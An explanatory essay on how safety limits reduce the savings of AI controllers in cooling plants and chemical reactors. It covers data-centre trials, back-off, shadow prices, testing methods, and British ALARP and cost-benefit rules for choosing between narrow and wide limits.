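The savings grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the AI had more data to learn from, they fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room to save, but they can't separate these effects. The AI also saved more when the weather was cool and the load low. On hot, busy days the machines ran near full capacity, which left fewer ways to save. A written limit probably reduces the savings least on such days, because the equipment already rules out most alternatives.

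Some of the program's 83 limits were complicated. One kept a temperature below a value that depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager. Whenever conflicting limits returned control to the old rules, the AI saved nothing. If that happened a tenth of the time, an AI that otherwise saved 13% would save 11.7% overall. The old rules were already sometimes running the plant in ways the AI was forbidden to, which is stronger evidence that the limits reduced the AI's usefulness unnecessarily.

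The largest loss of usefulness may have been indirect. Under the two-hour rule, which was meant to reduce wear, anyone turning a chiller off had to be sure that the others could handle the load for the next two hours, but the AI predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers and left the AI the remaining decisions. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* calls the number of chillers the most important decision in running a cooling plant, because chillers use the most power. At one of the sites, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts).

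Another approach uses separate learned controllers for slow and fast decisions. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that this saved energy in a simulated cooling plant while keeping the chillers within safe bounds. Nobody has compared the two approaches in the buildings where the trials took place, so we don't know how much the hand-written rules reduce usefulness.

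The price of each of the 83 limits is unknown for a similar reason. Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time, because each version would have had to run beside another for too long. A rough calculation shows how long. Suppose that, after matching for weather and load, the difference between two neighbouring days varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

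$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs of days. A saving of 9% takes 10 pairs, or 20 days. A limit that costs 2% takes 196 pairs, which is more than a year. Testing all 83 limits one after another would take about 89 years.

### Google's data centres

Google's data centres are often cited as an example of how much AI can save in cooling. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that recommended settings. They tested it at a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off, and reported that it cut cooling energy by 40%. This reduced the site's overhead, which is all the energy not used by the computers, by 15%. At a site where overhead was 12% of the computers' energy use, a cut of that size would save only about 1.6% of the total electricity bill.

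In 2018, Gamble and Gao reported that a newer system directly controlled the cooling at several data centres. The company had deliberately narrowed the AI's operating range, and Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings. Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

The 40% and 30% figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced the savings. The 2016 figure was for the energy used for cooling, and the 2018 one was for kilowatts per ton of cooling, which doesn't change when the building needs less cooling. If a plant uses 0.6 kilowatts per ton and its load falls from 1,000 tons to 700, it uses 30% less energy with no improvement in kilowatts per ton. The 2016 figure also came from comparing one site with the recommendations on and off, while the 2018 one came from comparing several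 sites with their own past performance. Operators carried out the recommendations themselves in 2016, whereas the later system could act every five minutes.

The rise from 12% to 30% is a further reason for doubt. Gamble and Gao attribute it to more data and describe wider bounds as a future step. If the bounds stayed the same, learning alone changed the result by 18 points, nearly twice the supposed loss from the restriction. To measure that loss, Google would have had to run the same version of the AI at the same sites with wide and narrow bounds in turn.

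*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticized the original figure for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the public sources don't establish that it was one.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

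*Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that overhead across all of Google's data centres in 2025 averaged 9% of the energy used by the computers, compared with 54% in an industry survey. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, gives the same comparison as 83% less overhead. Neither source separates the effect of AI from that of efficient buildings and equipment, so neither can be used to update the 30% figure.

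*AI cooling optimization* (2026), from the data-centre research group Uptime Institute, warns that the double-digit savings reported for AI are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. It also notes that the industry still refers to Google's 2016 result. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

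The closest thing to a measurement of how much usefulness is lost to restrictions comes from China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours in two rooms of a commercial data centre. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air past the servers. They reported energy savings of 14% to 21% without breaking any temperature limits.

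The operator loosened a capability limit in steps, letting the AI control only four of the units in each room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. In one room, the saving rose from 14% with four units to 16% with six and 20% with all of them, so the first four brought more than two-thirds of the full saving. For servers that draw 600 kilowatts, withholding most of the units from the AI would have reduced the saving by about 2 kilowatts.

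But the steps took place in May, September and late autumn, and the researchers compared all three with the old controllers' performance in May. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the season. In shorter tests on different mornings and afternoons, savings also tended to rise with the number of units. This suggests the effect is real but doesn't show how large it is.

The measured effect of a limit also depends on which energy use is counted. Zhan and colleagues counted only the energy used by the air-cooling units. The AI saved energy mainly by slowing the fans, and it opened the water valves slightly wider to compensate. They acknowledge that wider valves can make the chillers use a little more energy, which their measure leaves out. A limit on valve opening could therefore greatly reduce the measured savings but reduce the savings for the whole building by less, or even not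 at all.

The researchers also compared several methods on a small test rig with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit. Some of the rival controllers used less energy but let the air get too warm. Keeping the air cool enough requires the energy they saved that way, so a better limit on the controller would not recover it.

### Back-off

Plants lose some output even when a limit is exactly right, because they can't run exactly at it. Temperatures fluctuate, so the average has to stay some distance below the limit. This distance is the back-off. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the back-off is

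$$b = z\sigma,$$

where $z$ depends on how much of the time the temperature may exceed the limit. For 0.1% of the time, $z$ is 3.09.

Suppose a reactor's product begins to spoil above a certain temperature, and each degree closer to that limit earns another $1,500 a day. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the allowed chance of exceeding the limit is 0.1%, the back-off is about 6.2 °C, which costs about $9,270 a day. A controller that halves the standard deviation would also halve the back-off, saving about $4,635 a day.

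| Time allowed above the limit | Back-off and daily cost, spread of 2 °C | Back-off and daily cost, spread of 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 °C, $6,980 | 2.3 °C, $3,490 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 °C, $9,270 | 3.1 °C, $4,635 |
| 0.01% | 7.4 °C, $11,160 | 3.7 °C, $5,580 |

Reducing violations from 0.1% to 0.01% of the time increases the usefulness lost by only about a fifth. Reducing the spread preserves far more usefulness than accepting more violations.

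The calculation suits a limit on product quality better than one that triggers a shutdown. A temperature that rises past its average five times a day and is above the limit 0.1% of the time still crosses the limit about 15 times a year. That may be acceptable if each crossing slightly spoils a batch, but usually not if each one shuts down the plant. The calculation also assumes that the temperature follows a bell curve. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, would require a back-off of 31.6 standard deviations, or 63 °C. Engineers should check how often the plant's records show large swings before they trust either number.

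The margin that the chiller program added to its predictions was also a form of back-off. It was one standard deviation of the predictions from ten neural networks, so the more those predictions differed, the further the plant stayed from the limit. As the program gathered data and the predictions became more similar, the margin would have shrunk, which could be one reason the savings grew. But ten networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, so a narrow margin doesn't prove that the predictions are accurate.

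### Shadow prices

The $1,500 in the reactor example is a shadow price, the gain from loosening a limit by one unit. If $p(u)$ is the best result the plant can achieve when the limit is $u$, the shadow price is

$$\lambda = \frac{dp}{du}.$$

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains how to read a shadow price. A large one marks a serious bottleneck, while a price of zero means that loosening the limit slightly gains almost nothing. When the best chilled-water temperature lies inside its permitted range, both ends of the range have a price of zero. When it lies at the upper end, that end may have a positive price, but the lower end's price is still zero.

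Many refineries and chemical plants already calculate shadow prices for their limits. Their controllers work in two stages: the first finds the most economical steady state within the limits, and the second moves the plant there. In *Explainable LP-MPC*, Siang and O'Connor (2025), who work for a refinery and a control consultancy, say that commercial versions of the first stage report a shadow price for each variable at its limit. They want to use these prices to show engineers which limits are constraining the plant. They warn that operators who can't find out why a controller is cutting production may switch the whole controller off.

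In one small example, three measurements have limits. The first may move by 0.7 units either way and has a shadow price of about 56 per unit. The second may move by 27 units and has a shadow price of about 2. The third never reaches its limit, so its shadow price is zero. These prices can't be compared directly because the measurements use different units. Widening each range by a tenth would gain about 3.9 from the first and 5.3 from the second, even though the first has a much higher price per unit. Engineers should therefore multiply each price by a realistic change in that limit before ranking the limits.

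A shadow price holds only for small changes. If raising the reactor's limit by 5 °C would be worth $7,500 a day at the shadow price, but a pump reaches its maximum after 2 °C, the real gain is $3,000 a day. Siang and O'Connor add that even a minor disturbance can change which limits matter, so a price from a single moment may be misleading. The owner needs the average over the year, because a limit on chilled water might cost nothing all winter and a lot in July.

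Measuring the loss from each limit separately can also miss the loss they cause together. Suppose the feed pump and the cooling system each limit a reactor to 10 tonnes an hour. Raising both limits would increase production, but raising only one would not, so an engineer who tested them separately would conclude that neither reduces production.

### Measuring the cost in a working plant

A learned controller usually doesn't calculate shadow prices, so engineers have to estimate them from tests. They can start before the AI is running, by checking a year of the plant's records against the proposed limits. Wherever the plant broke a limit under its old rules, either the limit is too strict or the plant was running with more risk than anyone realised. Luo and colleagues found such conflicts only during their trials. This check takes little effort, but it covers only actions the plant took under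 the old rules.

Next, engineers can alternate the AI with the old controller and match the conditions, as in the chiller trials. Suppose the two controllers use this much power:

| Conditions | Old rules | AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 400 kW | 340 kW | 15% |
| High load | 800 kW | 760 kW | 5% |

If the AI ran at low load 70% of the time and the old rules did so only 30% of the time, the simple averages would be 466 and 680 kilowatts, an apparent saving of 31%. Comparing the two at the same load removes this error. With equal time at each load, the average of the two percentage savings is 10%, but total energy falls by only 8.3%, because the plant uses more energy at high load, where the percentage saving is smaller. The figure to report is 8.3%, since the owner pays for total energy.

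Switching back and forth between the AI and the old controllers works better than running each for one long block. In their longest test, Zhan and colleagues ran the AI for two weeks and then the old controllers for two weeks. They could match hours with similar server load, but any other change between June and July would have affected only one of the two periods.

Leaving out the hours after a planned handover is reasonable, because those handovers happen only for the test. But handovers that happen because the limits left the AI no permitted action would also happen in normal use, so the disturbed hours after them, and the hours when the fallback was in charge, should count against the AI. Excluding those hours would hide the loss of usefulness that the test should measure.

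For each override, the log also needs the predicted difference in energy use or output between the refused action and its replacement. If the AI picks only from permitted actions, as the chiller program did, there are no refusals to log, so the software has to record the best action that each limit removed. The chiller program already predicted the energy use of actions that it rejected because of the 24 limits on measurements. It mostly didn't generate the actions forbidden by the 59 limits on actions, so engineers would have to add those to the search in order to log them.

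Suppose the AI predicts that the best permitted action would use 300 kilowatts and the best refused one 285. Over a five-minute step, the limit appears to increase energy use by 1.25 kilowatt-hours. Adding up these amounts for each limit gives a first ranking of the limits, but the totals will probably be too high. The best refused action has the lowest predicted power use among thousands, so its prediction is more likely than most to be too low. The AI also has little data about actions it has never been allowed to take.

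A simulator gives a better estimate. Engineers can loosen one limit, retrain the AI to use the extra room, and simulate the same year under the old and new limits. Because the weather and load are identical in both runs, they can detect a difference of 1% or 2% without hundreds of days of testing. They should start with the limits at the top of the ranking and also loosen some of them in pairs. Testing every pair of 83 limits would take 3,403 comparisons, so engineers have to choose the pairs that affect the same equipment.

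Engineers can also use the simulator to separate the causes of lost usefulness. If loosening a limit saves energy and the simulated plant still never leaves the safe set, even when equipment fails, the limit was too coarse. If loosening it saves energy but also leads to more dangerous states, at least part of the extra energy was being used to avoid danger. To estimate how much usefulness is lost because of the AI's own shortcomings, engineers can use a slow search program to find the best possible actions for the same simulated weeks, within the same limits, and compare the results with the AI's.

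Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, and many owners will not have one either. Engineers can still use a rough simulator to choose the few limits worth testing on the real equipment. If they judge that a looser version of a limit is safe to try, they can alternate it daily with the old version. With the day-to-day variation assumed earlier, they could detect a 5% loss from the limit after about 32 pairs of days, or roughly two months.

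## Weighing safety against output

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant has tested limits on an AI and found two workable sets. With the wide limits the AI saves $600,000 a year, and with the narrow limits it saves $450,000. A severe accident would cost $50 million, counting harm to people and damage. The narrow limits make such an accident less likely, but nobody knows by how much. The owner has to decide how large the reduction in risk must be to justify giving up $150,000 a year.

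### Risk ceilings

One method is to set a level of risk that nobody may exceed, whatever the savings. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. An accident that kills 50 or more people should not happen at any one site more than once in 5,000 years. HSE still uses this framework for its own decisions, but not as guidance for companies.

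Suppose the severe accident would kill a particular operator one time in ten, because the operator is usually somewhere else. The worker's ceiling then allows one accident every 100 years. Accidents at that rate would cost an average of $500,000 a year, more than the AI saves with narrow limits. If the same accident could kill 50 people, the ceiling for disasters would be fifty times stricter.

HSE admits that its individual ceilings "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. HSE Network (2026) gives the latest rate of fatal injuries as 0.37 per 100,000 workers across all industries. The rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing, the worst sector, is 8.09, only about a twelfth of the ceiling. A ceiling makes sense if some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. But it doesn't distinguish between risks below it, so it usually can't help an owner choose between two sets of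 limits that both meet it.

### Cost-benefit analysis and ALARP

Cost-benefit analysis puts both sides into money. If the narrow limits prevent $\Delta$ accidents a year, they pay for themselves when

$$\Delta \ge \frac{\$150{,}000}{\$50{,}000{,}000} = 0.003,$$

or one accident fewer every 333 years. This treats a dollar of harm as equal to a dollar of saved energy, no matter who suffers the harm and who gets the saving.

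British law leans towards safety. Employers must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) the court decided that a precaution fails this test only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position, turns this into a formula. An employer may leave out a measure if

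$$\frac{\text{costs}}{\text{benefits}} > D,$$

where $D$ is the disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, the owner has to adopt the narrow limits if they prevent at least $150{,}000 / (10 \times 50{,}000{,}000) = 0.0003$ accidents a year.

The choice of factor therefore matters as much as the engineering. HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, the factor rose from 1 towards a suggested maximum of 10 as the risk approached the ceiling, on the principle that an owner should pay more to remove the same amount of risk when people are already in greater danger. A factor of 10 is for plants near the ceiling. At a factor of 3, the narrow limits would have to prevent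 0.001 accidents a year.

The calculation also depends on what the $50 million consists of. HSE counts avoided harm to people as a benefit, but subtracts other savings, such as avoided damage, from the cost of the measure. The factor then multiplies only the harm to people. If that harm makes up $20 million of the total, the narrow limits become compulsory when

$$150{,}000 - 30{,}000{,}000\,\Delta \le 10 \times 20{,}000{,}000\,\Delta,$$

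which gives about 0.00065 accidents a year, twice the earlier figure. The withdrawn guidance suggested that lost assets might count as a benefit, which would bring the answer back to 0.0003. The $150,000 belongs on the cost side either way, because HSE accepts productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure. It doesn't accept the argument that the owner can't afford the measure.

Discounting changes the result less. HSE recommends discounting costs by 3.5% a year and health and safety benefits by an effective 1.5%, because people value safety more as they get richer. Over 20 years, this would lower the unweighted threshold from 0.003 to about 0.0025 if the whole $50 million were harm to people.

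Most ALARP decisions don't involve this kind of calculation. Employers follow established good practice, and HSE won't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument or as a reason to drop an existing standard. The owner couldn't use the calculation to justify removing an independent trip, for example. But HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reserves more formal methods for high hazards and for complex or novel situations, and a learned controller in a chemical plant is usually both hazardous and novel. There is no separate test for AI, and HSE (2026) noted at a January board meeting that existing law requires employers to identify and manage the risks of using it.

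Good practice at one plant may not suit another. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, describes how inspectors challenged a proven reactor design by citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from a British reactor of a fundamentally different type. One proposed solution needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. An owner who copies an AI's limits from another site could make the same mistake.

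The starting limits also matter. HSE normally judges a measure against the plant's present situation, and Bampton (2025), in slides on ALARP, describes any relaxation of controls as exceptional. It might follow if new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than people thought, or if the number of people at risk fell sharply. Applied strictly, this approach would penalise an owner who starts with narrow limits and plans to widen them, which is otherwise the sensible order. Such an owner should write down at the start what evidence would justify wider limits, so that widening them is part of the original plan.

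### The dispute over gross disproportion

The legal basis for a factor as high as 10 is uncertain. In 2011 Lord Mance, a judge on the UK's Supreme Court, called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the law, and lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. Fingleton pointed out that the UK is an outlier in using the gross disproportion test and recommended replacing it with ordinary proportionality. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects this change to matter well beyond nuclear power. He has an interest in the change because his law firm had proposed almost the same wording.

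According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government will instead define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and it asked an expert panel to report on tolerable risk in the nuclear sector by June 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Stirling and Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that those pushing to deregulate nuclear power play down safety risks and deny that there are trade-offs.

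If the factor were 1 instead of 10, the owner of the example plant could keep the wide limits unless the narrow ones prevented ten times as many accidents.

### How much evidence the choice needs

To reject the narrow limits at a factor of 10, the owner has to show that they would prevent fewer than 0.0003 accidents a year. The narrow limits can't prevent more accidents than would happen under the wide ones, so it is enough to show that the accident rate under the wide limits is below 0.0003 a year. By the rule of three, that requires $3/0.0003 = 10{,}000$ plant-years without an accident, which no company will ever accumulate with one version of an AI. Even the unweighted threshold of 0.003 would require 1,000 plant-years.

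An independent protection layer makes the problem much easier. Suppose the plant has a trip that fails once in every 100 demands. An accident then requires both a demand and a failed trip, so 0.0003 accidents a year corresponds to 0.03 demands a year. The owner then needs $3/0.03 = 100$ plant-years without a demand. Ten similar plants could provide that in ten years if they all ran the same AI. If demands occur, the owner has to compare their rate with the rate under narrow limits, which takes longer.

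This shortcut is only as accurate as the 1 in 100 figure. If the trip fails once in 50 demands instead, the permitted demand rate halves and the evidence needed doubles to 200 plant-years. The count is also very weak evidence about accidents if the trip isn't independent of the AI.

### Constraints, penalties and unbeaten options

Engineers can usually set limits at more than two widths. Suppose they also consider medium limits and the plant's old rules, and arrive at these estimates, with the trip in place:

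| Option | Saving per year | Accidents per year | Saving minus accident cost | The same, with accident cost × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, no AI | $0 | 0.0006 | −$30,000 | −$300,000 |
| AI with narrow limits | $450,000 | 0.0002 | $440,000 | $350,000 |
| AI with medium limits | $500,000 | 0.0005 | $475,000 | $250,000 |
| AI with wide limits | $600,000 | 0.0008 | $560,000 | $200,000 |

The least controversial step is to discard any option that another one beats on both safety and savings. The AI with narrow limits saves more than the old rules and causes fewer accidents, so the old rules can be discarded. The three remaining options form what economists call a Pareto frontier, where improving safety means losing savings. Plotting the frontier requires trustworthy estimates of accidents and savings, but no price on accidents. It doesn't show which of the three options is best.

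Constrained optimisation picks the limits that save the most money while keeping the risk under a set level. If the owner allows at most 0.0005 accidents a year, it picks the medium limits. This assumes that somebody can justify the figure of 0.0005, and that reducing the risk further is worth nothing. The choice can also change because of a tiny change in the estimated risk. If a new estimate puts the medium limits at 0.00051, the owner has to switch to the narrow ones and lose $50,000 a year over a difference that no test could detect.

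A penalty weight avoids the jump by subtracting a fixed amount per accident from the saving:

$$\max_k \; J_k - wR_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the saving from option $k$, $R_k$ its accident frequency and $w$ the weight. Unweighted cost-benefit analysis sets $w$ at $50 million, and a disproportion factor of 10 sets it at $500 million. In the table, the wide limits win at the first weight and the narrow ones at the second, and the switch comes at $250 million, or a factor of 5. An owner who used the inspectors' starting factor of 3 for workers would therefore choose the wide limits.

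The medium limits are never the best choice, whatever weight the owner gives to safety. Moving from narrow to medium limits gains $50,000 for 0.0003 extra accidents a year, while moving from medium to wide gains $100,000 for the same increase. An owner who accepts that added risk for $50,000 should also accept it for $100,000. An owner who only tries different weights might never learn that the medium option exists, so it is better to plot the options first.

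Learned controllers use the same two formulas. The methods that Oh and colleagues survey include Lagrangian ones, which combine the two. The training program raises the penalty weight when violations exceed the allowed budget and lowers it when they fall below the budget. If the weight settles, its final value is the shadow price of the risk limit.

A controller learns almost nothing from a penalty on accidents, because accidents are rare. With one decision every five minutes, a plant that has 0.0006 accidents a year makes about 175 million decisions for each accident. Engineers therefore have to penalise something that happens more often, such as a temperature above 86 °C, or create accidents in a simulator. Either way, the weight in the training score no longer equals the price the owner puts on an accident, and somebody has to work out how the two are related.

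### Limits on the average and outright bans

A constraint on risk can apply to the average or to every single run. In the usual formulation for reinforcement learning, the controller $\pi$ maximises its expected score while the expected total of violations stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the size of the violation at step $t$. Oh and colleagues object that this still permits rare catastrophes. They require the probability of never reaching a failure state to be exactly 1, which amounts to a budget of zero.

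Suppose a reactor may spend an average of one minute a day above its temperature limit. One controller exceeds the limit for one minute every day. Another stays below it for almost four years, then exceeds it for a full day. Both average one minute a day and so satisfy the constraint, but the first slightly discolours the product and the second may destroy the reactor.

A compromise is to limit the average over only the worst cases, which statisticians call conditional value-at-risk. Over the worst 1% of days, the first controller averages one minute above the limit, while the second averages 100. This distinguishes the two controllers, but it still allows an event much rarer than one day in 100 if the event isn't too large.

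In a real plant, a ban on any violation can hold only for the conditions that engineers have specified. Sensors break and safety trips fail, so no plant has an accident frequency of exactly zero, and an owner who insisted on zero would have to shut the plant down. Even within the specified conditions, a ban reduces output, because the filter always has to allow for the worst case.

HSE's older rules for harmful substances in workplace air used both kinds of limit. In 2001 it set maximum exposure limits for substances with serious effects and no known safe level. Employers could never let exposure exceed these limits, and had to keep it as far below them as was reasonably practicable. For substances with a level that seemed safe, HSE set a standard that exposure could briefly exceed, as long as the employer brought it back down quickly and foreseeable peaks did no serious harm.

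For AI controllers, too, a limit on the average suits energy use, wear and product quality, where ten small violations do about as much harm as one ten times larger. A ban suits hazards such as a runaway reaction or a robot arm striking someone, where a single violation is an accident. A plant with such hazards needs a filter that blocks actions that would cause them in all the conditions its engineers have modelled. It also needs a limit on accident frequency to cover broken sensors, failed safety trips and whatever the model leaves out.

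### Objections to weighing

Many people object to putting a price on injury and death. HSE valued preventing a fatality at about £1 million in 2001, and the withdrawn guidance used a 2008 value of £1.65 million. Neither figure is the price of a life. The 2001 figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

Owners who refuse to put a price on preventing an accident still imply one when they choose the limits. In the table, an owner who keeps the wide limits gains $150,000 a year in return for 0.0006 extra accidents, and so values preventing an accident at no more than $250 million. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* argues that explicit values make decisions more consistent, and that they would increase spending on safety in some areas and curb it in others. This answers the objection to naming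 a price when small risks are spread over many people. But an operator who would pay £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk would not necessarily accept £100,000 to run a 1 in 10 risk, which is one reason to have ceilings on risk as well.

The accident frequencies are a more serious weakness, because for a learned controller they are often little better than guesses. But the owner only needs to know whether the number of accidents prevented per year is above or below the threshold. Suppose engineers believe the narrow limits prevent between 0.0001 and 0.001 accidents a year. Without weighting, the threshold is 0.003, so the wide limits are the better choice across the whole range. With a factor of 10, the threshold is 0.0003, which is inside the range, so the calculation doesn't show which limits are better. HSE expects employers to vary uncertain inputs in this way, particularly when they use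 the analysis to argue against a safety measure. If the answer changes within the plausible range, the owner should keep the narrow limits until there is better evidence, because a year of lost savings is easier to recover from than an explosion.

The estimates also go out of date. CISA and its partners warn that a model can become less accurate as the plant changes, which reduces both productivity and safety. They also warn that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime or distract operators into making mistakes. An analysis done when the AI was installed may therefore be wrong about both safety and output a year later, and the owner should repeat it after each retraining or change to the process.

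Another objection is that the owner collects the savings while workers and neighbours bear the risk. A cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, and an owner who counts only its own losses leaves out everyone else's. If insurance and other people would bear $40 million of the $50 million, the owner's threshold is 0.015 accidents a year, five times what it would be if the owner counted the full loss. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 injured more than 40 people, and HSE cites an estimate that its economic impact was £1 billion, much of which would not appear in one company's accounts.

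HSE's framework deals with part of this problem. It bases the ceilings on fairness, so that nobody has to accept a very high risk for other people's benefit, and applies cost-benefit reasoning mainly to risks below those ceilings. The disproportion factor then gives extra weight to the people at risk. But the neighbours still get no share of the $150,000 and no say in the estimates. Before choosing, an owner could at least show workers and neighbours the range of estimates and the factor, and let someone who doesn't benefit from the savings check both.

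The last objection is that delay is also dangerous if the AI is safer than the old rules. In the table, each year without the AI means 0.0004 more accidents than with narrow limits, as well as $450,000 in lost savings. An owner with a single plant who waited for 100 plant-years of evidence would forgo $45 million. HSE acknowledges that AI can bring real benefits for health and safety as well as new risks. Under the withdrawn guidance, owners were to ask what more they could do to reduce risk, and why they had not done it. A proven AI controller could be one answer to the first question, and the owner would then have to explain why they had not installed it.

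This is a good argument for starting early with narrow limits, which give the plant most of the savings while the owner gathers evidence. The argument is weak for wide limits, which the table shows cause more accidents than the old rules. It also assumes that the AI is safer, which the evidence has to establish.

### Avoiding the choice

The trade-off between narrow and wide limits applies only to the plant as it stands, and changing the plant may be cheaper than accepting either. Suppose a better temperature sensor costs $25,000 a year to own and maintain, and lets the AI use the wide limits with no more accidents than under the narrow ones. Each year, the plant then saves $575,000 and has 0.0002 accidents, which beats the narrow and medium limits outright. It also beats the wide limits without the sensor, even if no disproportion factor is applied, because the $25,000 reduces accidents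 by an amount worth $30,000.

Better protection can make narrow limits unnecessary. If the owner improves the trip so that it fails once in 1,000 demands, the wide limits lead to 0.00008 accidents a year and the narrow ones to 0.00002. The difference of 0.00006 is a fifth of the threshold at a factor of 10, so the owner may use the wide limits. An owner considering a costly limit on an AI should therefore first get a price for a second shut-off valve, and allow for faults that could disable both valves.

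A better model of the plant can also let a filter permit more actions at the same level of safety, as in the tank example. Developing the model mostly takes engineering time, but the gain is real only if the model is accurate.

Making the process itself less hazardous protects people even when the AI, the sensors and the trip all fail. Under the British rules on hazardous substances that HSE quotes, employers must first avoid a dangerous substance or replace it where reasonably practicable, then use engineering controls, and rely on protective equipment last. If the reactor held so little material that the worst accident cost $5 million, the narrow limits would be required at a factor of 10 only if they prevented at least 0.003 accidents a year. But smaller batches may mean more startups, so engineers would have to repeat the hazard analysis for the new process before widening the limits.
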